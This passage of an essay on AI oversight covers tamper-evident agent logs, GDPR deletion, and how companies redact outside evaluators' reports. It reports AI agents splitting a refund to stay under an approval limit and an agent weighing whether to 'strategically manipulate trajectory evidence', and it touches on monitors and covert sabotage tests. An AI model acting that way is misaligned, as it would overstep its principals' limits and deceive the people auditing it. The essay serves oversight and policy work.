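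Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Figuera describes several projects that issue signed receipts for agents' actions, but in most of them the agent's side holds the signing keys. According to Zhao, an international standard for AI logging was at the final-draft stage in September 2026 and a European one was awaiting approval. Sharif's format is an individual's draft that expires in February 2027 unless someone renews it.

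The new systems also leave out the agent's reasoning, which investigators need. Agent Flight Recorder omits the chain of thought, partly because it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and Sharif's format stores at most a hash of it. An investigator with either log could prove that the agent made two $90 payments but couldn't read its reasons for making them. A company that adopts one of these systems should keep the reasoning in a separate encrypted store and include a salted hash of it in the sealed log.

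### Keeping logs and deleting personal data

Investigators want old logs because customers may complain months after the event. Sharif's draft recommends keeping logs from high-risk systems for 12 months, twice the AI Act's minimum, and logs from other systems for six. But the GDPR lets companies keep personal data only as long as they need it, and Dana can ask the shop to erase hers. The shop can refuse if the law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim, but those exceptions won't cover every trace.

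Deleting an entry outright breaks the chain. Sharif's solution is a "tombstone", which replaces the contents with a note of when and why the company deleted them. The tombstone keeps the old entry's hash so the next entry still has a hash to match. It may also keep the fingerprint of the deleted content, which, if unsalted, could let someone confirm a guess about what Dana wrote.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, handles this more neatly by encrypting the sensitive contents and building the chain only from hashes and decisions. When the retention period ends, it wipes the encrypted contents and adds an entry recording the deletion, and the chain remains valid. A company could instead destroy the keys, but in a design like Agent Flight Recorder's, destroying the key to a single entry is not enough, because anyone with the batch key can recreate it. Bindschaedler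 and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys always satisfies the GDPR, since the remaining metadata may still identify a person.

The best compromise is to keep the two parts of the log for different lengths of time. The company could keep the hashes, counts and times for several years, and erase the contents and their salts after six or twelve months unless an incident or complaint has put deletion on hold.

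A tombstone looks the same whether the shop erased the entry at Dana's request or to hide its agent's mistake. Overseers should ask how many entries the company has erased, when and why, and check a sample of the erasures against customers' requests. If there is a cluster of erasures in the week before an audit, the company should explain it.

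## Deciding what overseers may publish

An overseer who has read complete, unaltered logs can rarely publish them. The public gets a report instead, and the company can usually remove information from it first. Suppose the lamp shop's auditor writes that the agent split Dana's $180 refund to stay under the $100 limit. The shop could reasonably ask the auditor to remove Dana's name and the limit, but not the fact that the agent split the refund. Most real disputes are over requests that are less clear-cut than these.

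### From a private report to a public one

The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack wrote a private report for OpenAI and then a public one. OpenAI agreed at the outset that they could describe the scope and main terms of their work. It could remove any other non-public information. According to METR, the changes included the following:

- OpenAI limited the public report to thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, citing intellectual property. The private report had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased others, and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets.
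- OpenAI removed some figures on the length of the transcripts and some background on how it had trained and used the main model.
- Part of one agent's name came out, so the agent appears as "PHASEONE[big]".
- The investigators left out search terms that named outside companies not yet publicly linked to the attack.

A paraphrase, like a summary, can obscure an agent's motive. One agent wrote, "Could strategically manipulate trajectory evidence?" The paraphrase "the agent considered changing its record" would leave unclear whether the agent meant to deceive anyone. Evaluators who can use only a limited number of quotations should therefore quote passages like this one.

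OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. Careful authors accept corrections, but a change of emphasis can affect readers as much as a cut, and it isn't marked with brackets the way a cut is. The investigators could have published OpenAI's comments, or at least kept them with the full report so that someone could check them later.

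### The terms of the 2026 reviews

METR has published under several sets of terms. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March, assesses a document in which Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotage. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The table compares these two with the investigation at OpenAI, METR's spring review of four companies, and the assessment that Transluce is now starting.

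| Review | Who may cut | Grounds | Who gets the full version | What readers learn about the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, from its own report | Intellectual property (four cuts), public safety (one) | METR | A footnote marks each cut, and METR comments on them |
| METR on four companies' internal agents | Each company, for its own non-public evidence | Company's approval needed | Each company gets a private report on itself | Whether any unexplained cut was important |
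| METR on the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | Any non-public information | OpenAI | Notes in the text, and whether any unexplained cut was important |
| METR on Anthropic's research | Anthropic | Any non-public information | Anthropic | Whether Anthropic made cuts, and whether findings depended on them |
| Transluce on OpenAI's tests | OpenAI may request cuts | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Whether the restrictions affected the conclusions |

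"Any non-public information" is a very broad ground because it covers almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company. The researchers who studied Claude's usage data had better terms, since Anthropic could review their write-ups on only four grounds.

Companies can control which evidence an evaluator publishes without controlling its conclusions. According to Backlist, the four companies in the spring review decided which non-public evidence METR could reveal but had no editorial control. Transluce also has editorial control of its report. Editorial control protects an evaluator from having to endorse something it doesn't believe, but it doesn't help readers understand why the evaluator reached its conclusions.

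The most serious restriction on Transluce is that it can publish results only on models that OpenAI has released, even though its staff will have access to at least one internal-only model. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so under Transluce's terms the investigators could not have published most of what they found.

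### What Anthropic removed in November

Most of the METR staff who assessed Anthropic's research concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI to do the research.

METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's report has a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some of the cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

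These cuts matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't examine what was cut.

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), having read the private version of the August report. METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

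The public and private versions of the risk report also gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up research (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The public version described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

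The public wording was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. Only someone with both versions could have noticed the omission, so evaluators should always have the right to say when a public summary gives a different impression from the private one.

### A parliamentary committee asks for the full report

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the cuts. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the full report or the missing information, because both were highly commercially sensitive. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

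Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity may be a reason not to publish something but does not prevent a company from showing it to a committee in confidence. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne is right that Anthropic's stated reason, a worry about other AI developers, doesn't fit a request from a parliamentary committee. Anthropic could fairly worry about leaks, because METR's staff work under detailed security rules and the letters don't mention any for the committee. But that is a reason to agree on conditions, such as letting members read the report in a supervised room and take no copies, rather than to refuse outright.

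### Tools for keeping cuts honest

METR puts a redaction summary statement at the top of its reports. In the Hugging Face report, METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions "except where explicitly noted". The investigators and OpenAI agreed on wording to describe each important cut. If they had failed to agree on the wording for one, METR would have had to change the statement, so readers would have known that something important was missing, even if not what it was.

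This practice is useful and takes little effort, and any auditor could copy it. Its weakness is that the evaluator decides what counts as important, so a reader who doubts METR's judgement about the evidence has no better reason to trust its judgement about what was cut.

For the Opus 4.6 review, METR had the full text of Anthropic's report, including five passages missing from the public version. METR judged those cuts by four criteria:

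1. **Scope:** what kind of material did the company remove, and how much?
2. **Justification:** is the reason it gave in public accurate?
3. **Balance:** do the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
4. **Materiality:** do any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report depend on the missing text?

METR found the cuts broadly reasonable, and they had little influence on its conclusions. But it thought one passage labelled as intellectual property contained none, only commercially sensitive information. It also thought the "public safety" label on another passage should have mentioned the company's operational security as well, and that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

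The criteria work well for text that a company has visibly removed, but they don't cover evidence that was never in the report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions privately, and METR did not assess whether each answer should have been public. One answer, about why the new model refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did, persuaded METR to drop an objection. Readers learn that Anthropic explained the cause, but not what it was.

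METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* has the same gap. Anthropic had requested no specific redactions in the report under review, so METR had none to judge, yet it still relied on non-public evidence. A report with no redactions can therefore rest on material that the public has never seen. Evaluators should apply the four criteria to everything that influenced their conclusions.

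An overseer can publish a company's private answers if the company agrees. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR discloses that Anthropic had found problems with its test of whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model's true score was probably lower than the published one. As a result, METR was slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

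A common standard would make it easier to compare evaluators' terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, publishes one called AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to describe the conditions it worked under at OpenAI, which should help readers notice restrictions that an evaluator might otherwise have mentioned in a footnote or forgotten. But the ban on publishing results about internal-only models will still apply, however clearly Transluce reports it.

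The last tool is to send the uncut report to someone with the power to act on it, as Transluce will do with the OpenAI Foundation's committee. A regulator would be more independent than the committee and could compare developers. If no suitable regulator exists, the company could let a second expert read everything and state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Readers would then no longer depend on a single organisation's judgement, although this wouldn't replace publication.

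### Are the companies' reasons good enough?

Anthropic gives information about computing power and training as examples of what it can't publish. The risk of imitation is a strong reason to withhold a training method, which a rival could copy within weeks. Safety is another reason, since Anthropic has called on the industry to slow down, and publishing ways to speed up research would work against that. The risk of imitation is a weaker reason to withhold results. Learning that a company's research is moving twice as fast may encourage a rival but doesn't tell it how to catch up. Companies should have to explain what a competitor could do with each passage they remove.

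**Security.** An unpatched flaw, such as the one in the shop's payment service, has to stay secret, but the shop can let the auditor describe it once the service has fixed it. Most security reasons for withholding information expire like this, so a security redaction should have a date on which the company must either lift it or justify it again.

The public doesn't need to know Dana's name or that she was in hospital. Protecting her privacy is a good reason to remove those details, but not to remove what the agent did. The reviews so far have hardly tested this argument, because they mostly concerned a company's own research and test runs, and the reasons given for removing material were mainly commercial.

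Evaluators have their own reason to hold back in what they publish. METR acknowledges that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. It says this concern affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report, though it stands by the report's substantive claims.

The concern is realistic, because OpenAI had no obligation to let anyone in. It is also the best argument against relying on companies to invite evaluators. An evaluator who needs a company's goodwill for the next investigation has a reason to be gentle in this one, and readers can't tell how gentle the evaluator was. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but admitting it doesn't remove the incentive.

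In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

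The criticism of METR's authority is hard to answer. The criticism of its independence is also serious, but METR's published work suggests that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic does. In November it disagreed with the company about the warning threshold and told readers that most of the best evidence was missing, and it probably would have done neither if Anthropic controlled it.

### Can the public rely on an evaluator's judgement?

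Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, thinks it should not have to. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes in a personal capacity that the study of how humans might lose control of AI is still at an early stage. No settled method exists for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. An evaluator's verdict that a company is "safe enough" would therefore rest on a string of debatable judgements. Cotra accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but wants them to see enough of the evidence to reach their own view. She expects three benefits:

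- **Companies could learn from each other.** Social and legal barriers make it hard for competitors to exchange details privately, so they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from what is public.
- **Outside scientists could take part.** They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than companies' employees from moving fast, so they might make a different trade-off between safety and speed.
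- **People could judge the evaluators.** If evaluators must show their evidence and methods, a company gains less from picking a friendly one.

The first benefit conflicts with the fear of imitation, since a rival could learn from the same report how to monitor its agents and how to train them faster. Companies can often share what they learned about monitoring without revealing their training methods. For example, a description of how a monitor missed a split refund would help other developers protect their customers, and it need not include anything about how the model learned to reason.

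The third benefit is the most persuasive. At OpenAI, AI readers made mistakes that the investigators caught only later, and an outsider with the evidence might have caught others. But evidence in a report can't fully solve this, because the investigators chose it. Cotra seems too generous in believing that a careful reader's interpretation of the Hugging Face report is about as good as her own. The reader sees thirty raw excerpts from about 1,300 transcripts and can check what the investigators concluded from them, but not whether another thirty would have given a different picture. The investigators described their methods in an appendix but did not publish their code or the instructions they gave the AI readers. Cotra concedes that limited time and companies' secrets make full transparency impossible.

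Publishing those instructions, with any secrets removed, would be a good next step. They would show what the investigators searched for and what they didn't.

### How air accident investigators do it

American air accident investigators have long had a similar problem. A cockpit voice recorder captures pilots' private conversations, sometimes including their last words, and may also hold the best evidence of why an aircraft crashed. Federal law bars the National Transportation Safety Board from releasing the recording to the public but requires it to publish any part of the transcript that it considers relevant to the accident.

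A small group listens to the recording and writes the transcript. The group usually includes Board staff and specialists from the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union. Symbols in the transcript mark swear words, words nobody could make out and words with no bearing on the accident, so readers can see where something is missing. By law, the Board must publish the relevant parts at its public hearing or, if it doesn't hold one, when it releases most of its other factual reports.

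Several legal powers make this possible:

- **The recording has to exist.** Aviation rules require airliners to carry working recorders, and operators must preserve them after an accident.
- **The Board can take the evidence.** It can inspect aircraft and records, and issue subpoenas. Anyone who knowingly conceals or withholds part of the aircraft, or property that was on board, risks up to ten years in prison.
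- **The Board decides what is relevant.** The airline can argue for a cut but can't make one.
- **Lawsuits have limited reach.** A court can give a litigant the recording only if a judge has heard it in private and decided that the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial. Nobody can use the Board's report as evidence in a claim for damages.
- **Trade secrets can give way to safety.** The Board may publish one to protect health and safety, normally after the company has had a chance to comment.

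These powers free the Board from most of the pressure METR faces. An airline that found the last report harsh can't shut investigators out of the next investigation. The specialists who heard the recording can submit their own proposed findings if they think the Board has misinterpreted it. The public still has to trust the Board's choice of excerpts, but people with competing interests have heard the whole recording and can object.

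The comparison with aviation has limits. A few people can listen to all of a recording that lasts hours, but nobody can read 1,300 transcripts of millions of words. Pilots' conversations also rarely contain valuable trade secrets, whereas an agent's reasoning may be both the cause of an incident and something a competitor would pay for. An AI investigation board would therefore need the trade-secret power far more often than the aviation board does, and companies would fight its use much harder.

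### Terms to agree before anyone reads the logs

Without such a law, an overseer has to get its protection from the access agreement, and its bargaining position is strongest before it starts work. The agreement should include these terms:

1. The company may cut only on listed grounds, such as personal data, security and named kinds of trade secret. "Non-public" is not a ground.
2. It has a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, to ask for cuts. After that, the overseer may publish.
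3. It can't remove a conclusion, a statement that evidence is missing, or the overseer's opinion of a cut.
4. Each cut has a label with its reason, its approximate length and its effect on the findings. Security cuts also have an end date.
5. Someone outside the company settles disputes, and a regulator or independent custodian keeps the full version.

In the lamp shop's case, the published report could read: "The agent divided one refund into two payments, each below the amount that requires a manager's approval. [Amount removed: business information. The finding does not depend on it.]" A second note could state that the auditor will describe a flaw in the payment service once the service has fixed it, or after 90 days at the latest. Readers would know what the agent did and what the auditor had left out. The report would not mention Dana.
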